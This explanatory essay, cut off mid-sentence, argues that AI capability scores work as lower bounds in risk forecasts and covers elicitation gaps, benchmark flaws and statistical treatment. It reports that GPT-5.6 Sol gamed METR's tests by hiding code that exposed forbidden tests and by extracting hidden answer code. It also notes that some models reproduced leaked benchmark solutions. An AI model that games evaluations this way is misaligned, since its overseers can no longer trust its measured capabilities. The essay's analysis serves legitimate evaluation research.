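# Treating a capability evaluation as a lower bound in AI risk forecasts

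## What a capability score shows and what a forecast needs to know

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do with the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that the testers specify. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. The tests that matter most for risk measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or carry out AI research with little supervision. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Forecasters use the same scores to estimate when AI systems will be capable enough to make serious harm possible, and whether a law or safeguard will be in force by then.

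Many evaluators now read a score as a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much and someone with better methods may get more out of it. That reading is sound, but a lower bound doesn't provide the dates and probabilities a forecast needs.

### One model, two set-ups

In a hypothetical test, testers give a model twenty small programs, each with one security flaw. For each program, the model has to find the flaw and write an input that makes the program crash. The testers run the input and record a pass if the program crashes. The model passes on six of the twenty.

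That six depends on several choices. The prompt is the text that gives the model the task, and even its layout can affect the score. *We need a science of evals*, an essay from the evaluation group Apollo Research, cites 2023 work in which small formatting changes moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. Tools are what the model can use to do more than write text, such as a command line where it can run the program and see what happens. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and retry. The number of attempts determines whether the model can still complete the task after one bad start. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write during one task, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

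Suppose the first team gave the model a two-line instruction, no tools, no scaffolding, one attempt per program and 10,000 tokens. Six months later, another team tests the same model with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. This team provides a command line, scaffolding, five attempts and 200,000 tokens, and the model passes on ten programs. The earlier score of six out of twenty measured what the model could do with no tools, one attempt per program and a small token limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the set-up as a claim only about a testing configuration. When Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, invited proposals for new tests in early 2025, it required clear documentation of the model, the scaffolding and the prompts.

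### What a pass proves and what a failure leaves open

Once testers have seen the model crash a program, no later discovery about prompts or tools can undo the result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, count such a pass as conclusive evidence that the model has the capability. They are more cautious about generalising from it. A model that answers 60% of one set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may not do as well on real-world tasks, which are not drawn from the set. A pass can also mislead if the model saw the solution during training or made a lucky guess. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asks evaluators in its guidelines to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they discard a high score.

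A failure shows much less about what a model can do. Suppose the first team rereads the records of its fourteen failures. In one, the testing software cut off the end of the instructions. In two, the model refused on ethical grounds to write an attack. In another, it submitted an answer without checking it and left most of its tokens unused. METR calls such failures spurious, because a bug fix or a little extra training removes them on almost any task, and it instructs evaluators to repair them or count the run as a success. It calls a failure real when there is no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, though it allows that better scaffolding might have helped even then. Some failures fit neither category. For example, a model that checks every step may do well on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones. METR described this scheme as informed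 guesswork that it had not confirmed by experiment, so evaluators should treat the categories as tentative.

Repeating a test helps a little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and requires consistent failure across similar tasks before diagnosing a weakness. But a poor set-up also produces consistent failures. A model that fails ten tasks because it has no command line gets the same score as one that fails them because it lacks the skill. A score is treated as a lower bound because, as the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, states, evaluations can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

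### Floor, gap, lag, ceiling and band

Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) or more computation per task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also lists choosing the best of several candidate answers and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the effort a motivated bad actor would make as its standard, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

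The floor is the level that testers have shown a model can reach, treated as a lower bound on what it can do. In the imagined test, the floor is six programs, then rises to ten when the second team reports. The elicitation gap is the difference between the first measured score and the best score anyone later gets from the same weights. In this test, the gap is four programs. Real gaps can be large. UK AISI cites research that equates the gain from elicitation with the gain from five to twenty times more training compute.

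The elicitation lag is the time from the first test of a model until someone shows the same weights reaching a given higher level. The lag to ten programs is six months. The lag to fifteen would be longer, and the model might never reach that level, so a lag is meaningful only if the level is stated. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, starts from the observation that people have sometimes drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release.

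The ceiling is a stated upper quantile, such as the 95th percentile, of what people will have shown the same weights can do by a given date. A forecaster who sets a 95th-percentile ceiling of fourteen programs for one year after the first test still gives a 5% chance that someone will have shown more by then. The ceiling rises with later dates because more time allows more attempts at elicitation. The band is the range between the floor and ceiling at a given date, with probabilities attached. On the day of the first test, the band for a year later runs from six programs to fourteen. The second team's result raises the floor to ten and gives the forecaster a reason to reconsider the ceiling.

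### Where the lower-bound reading came from

This observation is older than the terms now used for it. In 2020, people experimenting with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, found that rewording a prompt often turned a reported failure into a success. Evaluators made this a working rule around 2024. METR's March 2024 guidelines aim for a score that represents what a model could do with plausible post-training enhancement, meaning techniques that improve a finished model without training a new one. METR reasoned in part that once a model is in wide use, many people will try many approaches, and it is hard to predict how much clever prompting will achieve. A companion report by METR (2024) proposed adding a safety margin for whatever later enhancements might unlock, whether the developer finds them or an outsider does with stolen weights. The phrase "elicitation gaps" appears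 in METR's evaluation guide, and *Frontier Lag* credits Apollo Research with a related finding in 2024 that models which fail without tools often succeed with them.

OpenAI then adopted the idea in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the capability levels at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling"; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the passage in full. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart think current methods cannot do this, while Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* tries to make it possible by having testers stand in for the most dangerous user. These sources all accept that a score is a lower bound.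 *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers explicitly publish scores as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions, so that others know what nobody tested.

### Why a forecast needs more than a floor

A company deciding whether to release an existing model can use a lower bound on its capabilities if it adds caution. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers leaving a buffer for better techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. If the caution turns out to be excessive, the result is a delay or an unneeded safeguard.

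A forecaster cannot use that method. A result of "at least six programs" is compatible with a true level of seven or of nineteen, so a dangerous model could exist today or be years away. Adding a generous margin to every input would make all the dates too early by an unknown amount, and readers could no longer tell the estimate from the caution. The forecast needs a probability distribution over dates. In *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, a discussion of an Apollo Research essay, one commenter considers strict guarantees about future elicitation unattainable but thinks a predicted range with a 95% upper bound is achievable. The second kind of claim is the useful one here. It requires evidence about how much and how quickly scores on the same weights tend to rise, which a single test does not provide.

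### The two dates

A risk forecast of this kind compares the date AI systems reach the danger level with the date a response takes effect. The danger level is the capability at which serious harm becomes possible under the risk model. The response might be a law, a restriction on access or a new security requirement, and it is usually prompted by something people can see, such as a published score.

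Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out how late such a signal runs in a simple model. They put dangers on a single scale and write *y*ₜ for the level that AI systems can truly reach at time *t*. Their estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test has detected. A test for something beyond *y*ₜ always fails and there are no false alarms, so ŷ can never exceed *y*ₜ. Tests detect dangers at a rate *r*, which can vary along the scale, and the probability that ŷ lies at or below some level *x* is

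exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*ₜ.

That is the chance that testing missed everything between *x* and the truth. If the rate is a constant *k*, the estimate soon settles at about 1/*k* below the true level on average. In the authors' illustration, danger rises by one unit per time step, and good tests detect that it has crossed a threshold after an expected 0.5 steps. Tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 steps when they detect it, and have just under a one in ten chance of missing it altogether. A poor elicitation set-up acts like a low *r*. The authors warn that these rates are hard to measure in practice, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

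A forecaster who treats a lower bound as a best estimate misjudges the danger date and the response date by different amounts. The danger date depends on what anyone can get a model to do, while the response date depends on what people have published and how long institutions take to act. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the danger level is sixteen programs, that first-test scores of the newest models start at six and rise by four a year, and that regulators begin work when a published score reaches twelve and need nine months. If the first-test scores show everything the models can do, the danger arrives at month 30 and the response at month 27, three months earlier. If skilled users can immediately get four more programs than the first testers out of every new model, the danger arrives at month 18. If nobody publishes the better results, the response still arrives at month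 27, nine months too late. If other teams publish them six months after each first test, regulators start at month 12 and finish at month 21, so the danger date has moved by twelve months and the response date by six. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of raising the score by four in both calculations, which assumes that regulators react to results nobody has yet shown them.

### The order of work

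Each step in the forecast uses the result of the step before it.

1. Decide what the score bounds: which model, which tasks, what success rate and which set-up. Six programs with no tools is a floor for crashing small programs, and perhaps for little else.
2. Measure the gap, from cases in which testers returned to the same weights with better methods.
3. Estimate the lag, counting the models whose scores have not yet risen as well as those whose scores have.
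4. Set the ceiling for each future date, at a stated quantile.
5. Date the crossing of the danger level, as a distribution that allows for new models as well as better use of existing ones.
6. Model the response from what regulators and the public will have seen at each date, and add the time they need to act.
7. Compare the dates within each simulated future, so that a run in which better results appear early changes both the danger and the reaction to it.

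## Deciding what a particular score is a lower bound on

In the imagined test, the second team got the model to crash ten programs out of twenty. Ten is a safe lower bound for some forecasts and an overestimate for others, depending on which system the forecast is about, at what date, and who is using the system. A forecaster has to decide these points before modelling anything.

### Which system, which date and whose effort

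A model's weights and the system built around them can have very different capabilities. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, researchers hid nine weaknesses in software and built a search pipeline around a very small language model. The full pipeline found all nine. After the researchers removed the components they had written by hand, the same model found none that they could confirm with a crash. The score of nine out of nine is a lower bound on what the pipeline can do, and treating it as a lower bound on the model's own contribution would greatly overestimate what that model can do elsewhere.

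A score achieved today is also a lower bound on what people can do with the model next year, because anyone who still has the weights and the set-up can repeat the result. But it isn't necessarily a lower bound for earlier dates. If a team in 2026 gets a high score from a 2024 model by using 2026 scaffolding, that score is not a lower bound on what attackers could do with the model in 2024, when nobody had the scaffolding.

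Deciding what a score is a lower bound on also means deciding whose effort counts. A developer can switch off a model's refusals, fine-tune it and spend heavily on each task. A well-funded attacker with stolen weights can do much of this, and a member of the public with an ordinary account can do very little of it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study of token budgets, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) treat results at high budgets as evidence about well-resourced actors and results at low budgets as evidence about everyone else. They also specify that their scores bound what simple, general and reproducible methods can get out of a model. They did not try to get the most out of each model.

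If the developer had switched off refusals for the second team, the team's score of ten out of twenty would be a lower bound on only some quantities.

| Quantity to forecast | Is ten a floor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What a team with the same access and software can do today | Yes | It can repeat the runs |
| The best result anyone will have got from these weights in a year | Yes | The existing result already counts |
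| What a customer can get from the public product today | No | The product may refuse, and the customer lacks the scaffolding |
| What the model does in a single attempt | No | The team allowed five |
| How well the model finds flaws in commercial software | No | The test programs were small, and each was known to have a flaw |

The danger date depends on what people can do, and the response date depends on what they have published, so each needs its own lower bound on capability. If the risk model is about criminals using public products, the lower bound used for the danger date has to come from tests of those products.

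### Errors that push a score too high

Even when the forecaster has chosen the right quantity, a score can exceed a model's true capability, for example because the answers leaked into its training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports signs of leakage in every frontier model the company probed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, reproduced details of the description and the original programmer's fix word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model recalled that parameter from later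 versions of the software in its written reasoning.

Lenient grading has a similar effect. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes 225 automated attacks meant to get Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give harmful help. A second language model judged 40% of the attacks successful, but a researcher who read those responses found usable harmful content in none. Only one person read them, once each, so the exact rates are uncertain. Scores from three automated graders using a stricter rubric also indicated that the first judge had greatly overstated Claude's compliance relative to the other model in the study.

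Allowing a model repeated attempts raises its score, but whether the higher score is a valid lower bound depends on the user. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That is a lower bound for a user who can make five attempts and recognise the one that worked, but the lower bound is 10% for a user who has to trust the first answer.

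Recognising a correct answer is often the hard part. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. One version of the experiment told the model after each submission whether the answer was right, and the other confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Someone asking a new scientific question has no answer key, so a score that relied on one is not a lower bound on what the model can do for them. The feedback gives no unfair advantage when the task is to crash a program, because a real user can run the program and see whether it crashes.

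Test tasks also tend to be easier than real work. They come with a clear goal, a known solution and an automatic check, while an attacker may have to find the target first, avoid detection and cope with incomplete information.

### Three time horizons for one model

A score can depend on how the testers treat cheating, and the clearest recent example is METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, recorded how consistently it finished each one, and calculated the time horizon from the results.

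METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In some runs, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it was not supposed to see. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

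| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings. Forecasters use the doubling time of this quantity to predict when future capabilities will arrive.

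The 270-hour figure is not a lower bound on programming ability, because it includes credit for work the model didn't do. Extracting hidden code does show some skill at getting around restrictions, which a risk model about uncontrolled AI systems might count separately. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon, which made the interval very wide. Counting them as failures is the most cautious of the three treatments, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. But the resulting 11.3 hours is still a central estimate. A forecaster who needs a lower bound should start nearer the bottom of its interval, at 5 hours, and even that assumes METR caught most of the cheating.

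METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, rather than on the time horizon. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Errors that push a score too low

Faulty tests can also fail a model that has solved the problem. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its earlier models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the problem description didn't. For example, one test tried to import a function by a particular name, so a correct solution that used a different name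 failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

OpenAI audited problems that a model had often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and a forecaster who attributed that slowdown to the models alone would have overlooked the limit set by the test.

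OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set, and human engineers found 249. Most of the faults would make correct work fail, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

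The audit's figures suggest that errors that raise the score matter here too. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. If 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Tests that check too little account for only about 30 tasks in the agent-led review. For the other broken tasks it passed, the model must have matched requirements that the prompt omitted or misstated, by a good guess, by luck or because it had seen the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Nobody can tell from the overall score whether the benchmark's errors raise or lower it on balance.

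### Separating noise from shortfall

Economists worked on a similar measurement problem in the 1970s. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, wanted to estimate the most that a firm could produce from given inputs. Luck and measurement error can move a firm's recorded output in either direction, while waste and poor management only lower it. A farmer who loses a crop to drought is unlucky, not inefficient, and a good method should be able to tell the difference. Their approach is now called stochastic frontier analysis. In the notation that Nguyen, Sickles and Zelenyuk (2021), in *Efficiency Analysis with Stochastic Frontier Models using Popular Statistical Softwares*, use for the error terms, and with a single letter *x* for the maximum, the model is

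*y* = *x* + *v* − *u*, with *u* ≥ 0.

For an AI evaluation, *y* is the score and *x* is the capability the forecaster has chosen to estimate. The noise *v* averages zero and comes from things such as a lucky run or an unusually easy sample of tasks. The shortfall *u*, which is never negative, is the capability the testers failed to elicit. A score of six programs could come from a capability of six with no noise or shortfall, or from a capability of ten with a shortfall of four. It could also come from a capability of five and one lucky pass, in which case the score is higher than the capability and is not a lower bound on it.

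Leaked answers and cheating raise scores on average, so they fit neither the noise term, which averages zero, nor the shortfall term, which can't be negative. The forecaster has to remove their effect before using the formula or add a separate term for it.

Economists included *v* because earlier methods allowed only for the shortfall, so a single freak observation could move the whole estimated maximum. A forecaster who takes the best of several noisy scores as a hard floor has the same problem. If five set-ups are equally good, the best of their five scores will exceed their true level by 1.16 standard deviations of the noise on average. Rerunning the top-scoring set-up on new tasks removes most of this error.

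*v* and *u* cannot be separated using one score, because the score reflects only their combined effect. Aigner and colleagues could estimate the typical size of each because they had data on many firms. Noise spreads results evenly around the maximum and shortfalls stretch the spread downwards, so the lopsidedness of the data helps to estimate *u*. But the method needs a lot of data, and forecasters rarely have as many as 50 comparable evaluations. In one simulation by Aigner and colleagues, with 50 artificial observations and more noise than shortfall, the average estimate of the parameter that sets the size of the shortfall was 0.12, while the true value was 0.41.

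Nguyen and colleagues explain that one observation per firm gives no consistent estimate of a particular firm's shortfall, even with thousands of firms. Repeated observations of the same firm help. For an AI model, repeating a test in the same set-up averages out the noise but does not reduce the shortfall, because every run has the same weak prompt or missing tool. Learning about the shortfall, *u*, requires testing the same weights again with better methods.

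A retest may still reveal only part of the shortfall, because it compares a poor set-up with the best one anyone has tried, and that one may fall short too. One standard method for repeated observations of firms has the same limitation, because it compares each firm with the best in the sample, which it assumes to be fully efficient. The basic model also assumes that a firm's inefficiency, *u*, is unrelated to its inputs, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as usually implausible. A similar problem arises with AI models. McFadyen and colleagues found that tests with a fixed token budget can understate the capabilities of newer models by more than those of older ones, so a shortfall estimated from old models may be too small for the next one.

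### Entering the score in a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the capability before anyone sees the score, and uses the score to update it to a posterior. A forecaster can enter the score as a censored observation, which means that the capability is at least as high as the score, or can give a separate distribution to the amount by which the score understates the capability.

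*Truncated or Censored Data*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, explains censoring with a household scale that doesn't report values above 300 pounds. When someone exceeds the limit, the scale shows only that they weigh more than 300 pounds. If weights follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, this observation contributes to the likelihood the probability of exceeding the limit, 1 − Φ((300 − *μ*)/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

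For a capability score, the equivalent statement is that *x* is at least *y*. Suppose the prior for *x* is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The update removes everything below the floor and rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to one. With *φ* as the standard normal density, the posterior mean is

*φ*(*y*) / (1 − Φ(*y*)).

For a floor at 0, this is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. For a floor at 1, it is 0.242/0.159, or 1.53.

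The prior alone determines the relative probabilities of capability levels above the floor. If a capability of 2 was three times as likely as some higher level under the prior, it still is under the posterior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation while keeping the floor at 1 raises the posterior mean from 1.53 to 2.28, and the 95th percentile from 2.4 to 4.3, without any new evidence about the model. The shape of the prior also matters. When the floor rose from 0 to 1, the average distance above it shrank from 0.80 to 0.53, but only because the normal distribution has a thin upper tail. An exponential tail would have kept the distance constant, so the shrinkage is not evidence that higher-scoring models have less left to elicit.

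Censoring also treats every size of shortfall between the score and the true capability as equally likely. A score of 0 counts as equally probable whether the true level is 0.1 or 3, which is hard to defend if the testers did careful work.

van den Broeck, Koop and colleagues (1992), in *Stochastic Frontier Models*, gave the shortfall an explicit distribution instead. They tried several shapes, weighted each according to its prior probability and how well it fitted the data, and set the prior for the shortfall from a single judgement about median efficiency. A forecaster could similarly start from a median elicitation gap and compare a few shapes. If the shortfall is exponential with an average of 1 and there is no noise, a score of 0 gives a posterior mean of 0.53, compared with 0.80 under censoring, because large shortfalls are now less likely than small ones.

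The table gives posterior means for both methods with the same standard normal prior. The sizes of the noise and shortfall are illustrative.

| How the score enters the model | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Censored, no noise | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| Censored, noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Exponential shortfall averaging 1, no noise | 0.53 | 1.37 |
| Exponential shortfall averaging 0.5, no noise | 0.37 | 1.28 |

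Adding noise to the censored version lowers the mean because the true capability may now be below the score. Censoring is reasonable when a forecaster knows nothing about the shortfall, provided they show how much the answer changes with the prior. Once comparable models have been retested, an explicit distribution is better because it can use the results.

### A check for published scores

A reader can go through these points before treating a published score as a floor.

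1. Write down the quantity the forecast needs, including the actor and the date. If that actor lacks the tester's tools, access or budget, look for another score.
2. Look for evidence of leaked answers and cheating, and for the score with suspect passes counted as failures. If the publisher gives neither, don't use the score as a hard floor.
3. Find out how many attempts the model had and how it learned which one was right. Use the single-attempt score if the real user couldn't check the answers.
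4. Read some of the failures. If the tests rejected correct work, the shortfall includes errors in the test as well as weak elicitation.
5. Use the lower end of the confidence interval, or include the noise in the model.
6. Ask whether anyone has retested the same weights with better methods. If nobody has, the estimate above the floor is a prior, and the forecast should label it as one.

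## How far scores rise when the same model is tested again

A comparison measures a true elicitation gap only if the weights stay the same and only the set-up changes. Fewer comparisons meet this condition than it seems, because the later score often belongs to a newer model, or to a newer version under the same name, and part of the rise then comes from extra training. Fine-tuning is a borderline case because it changes the weights. It counts here if testers start from the finished model and add only a little training.

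The gains in such comparisons range from zero to almost the full scale of the test. Much of this variation comes from how poor the first set-up was and whether the model can check its own work on the task.

### Two early cases

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which no model did well. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning or running the code. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, considered this unrealistically hard. They built Naptime, which gave models a code browser, Python, a debugger and up to 16 steps, and automatically checked whether each attack worked.

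One group of tests required the model to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an input spill into neighbouring memory. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 on a single attempt and 0.20 with twenty attempts. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. Barnett and Thiergart use this increase to argue that a test cannot set an upper bound. But the gain varied widely among the four models tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.01 to 0.40 on a single attempt and from 0.02 to 0.99 with twenty, while the single-attempt scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed. Flash's low score was partly due to the prompt. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score with twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

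The other group of tests asked for an input that crashes the program. The announced gain on these tests, from 0.24 to 0.76, compares two different models. Meta's original scores, in Hugging Face's *exploit tests*, show that the 0.24 belongs to Mistral Small. GPT-4 Turbo, which got the 0.76, had started at 0.16. Part of its rise came from a new detector rather than from elicitation. Glazunov and Brand added the detector to catch memory errors more consistently, which doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score to 0.32 with the old prompt. They also found that some programs had an easy, unintended way to crash.

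With that shortcut removed and the detector switched on throughout, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.32 to 0.55. The average gain across all four models was 0.21 over twenty attempts but only 0.03 on a single attempt, and two models did worse with the tools. The tools helped most when a model could try several ideas and find out which one worked.

Other work from 2024 suggests that such gains also occurred on real software. IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) describes a test on 15 real vulnerabilities. Teams of GPT-4 agents succeeded on 53% of them within five attempts and beat a single GPT-4 agent that had no description of the flaw. Willison (2024) reports that Naptime's successor, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unknown flaw in the database software SQLite. There is no earlier score to compare with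 that discovery, so it shows that a gap existed but not how large it was.

Model names also need checking in the early results on SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified. In late 2023 the SWE-bench paper reported that Claude 2 fixed about 2% of the bugs, and in spring 2024 GPT-4 Turbo reached 12.5% with a scaffold called SWE-agent. These scores come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't show how much either model improved. With a simple set-up that retrieved some files and asked for a fix, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.3% on the public leaderboard, so its gain was about 11 points.

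In both cases, the first testers had given the model no way to run anything. A forecaster shouldn't expect a similar jump from a model that had a command line and several attempts in its first test.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

A rise of 0.69 on a security test can't be compared directly with a rise of five points on a medical test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common scale called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement.

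1. Take a model trained efficiently with compute *C* and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on often supported only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but the comparison can't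 show how much more.

They sorted enhancements into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser
- prompting, such as solved examples or a request to think step by step
- scaffolding
- methods for choosing among several candidate solutions
- better data for fine-tuning

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. The upper limit was not 20, though people often summarize the results as a typical range of 5 to 20. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, combined with a majority vote among many answers, gave a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, though some methods needed a hundred times as much compute to produce each answer.

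A forecaster can convert these factors into years of growth in training compute, but only for the kind of task on which someone measured the gain. If frontier training compute grew fourfold a year and nothing else improved (an illustrative assumption), a gain of 5 would equal about 1.2 years (ln 5 / ln 4), and a gain of 20 about 2.2 years. The conversion doesn't extend to other tasks because extra training compute improves a model at most tasks, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks.

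Publication bias also pushes the estimates up, because Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published work, usually the paper that introduced the technique, and techniques that don't help are seldom published. They placed little confidence in any single figure and left open how much several enhancements help when combined.

Since 2023, developers have built many of these enhancements into their models. Reasoning models work through problems step by step without a special prompt, and training now covers tool use. Applying the old factors to a new model therefore risks counting the same improvement twice.

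Better prompting can raise some models' scores more than others'. *Humains-Junior* (2025) added the same structured prompt to four unchanged models on a test of factual accuracy. GPT-4o gained 11.8 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.3. The test had only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to about four points, and only GPT-4o's gain clearly stands out from the noise. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had started within a point of each other, so a forecaster could not have inferred from a model's first score alone how much it would gain.

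### The same model with more tokens

The largest recent set of comparisons is the June 2026 study of token budgets by McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI. In the main experiment, they ran six models (Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added UK AISI's existing results on two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which require the model to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The study covers twelve models in all.

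Each model attempted every task five times under each feedback condition, with a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part and carried on. The run stopped early if a second model judged three consecutive submitted answers equivalent.

The table compares scores at the budgets other evaluators usually allow with scores at the study's own limits. The last column is the average gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets, calculated from the published figures.

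| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
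| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose almost as little as on SWE-Bench Pro, but the usual token limit was already close to the study's own, so the models had few extra tokens to use. Their gain per doubling of the budget was not far below that on FrontierMath. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens instead of the usual limits. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly changed even though the budget grew more than six-hundredfold.

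The two large average gains are also imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues report a spread of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, almost as large as the gains. They used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving about one and a half more problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

To decide whether a score was still growing at the limit, they calculated

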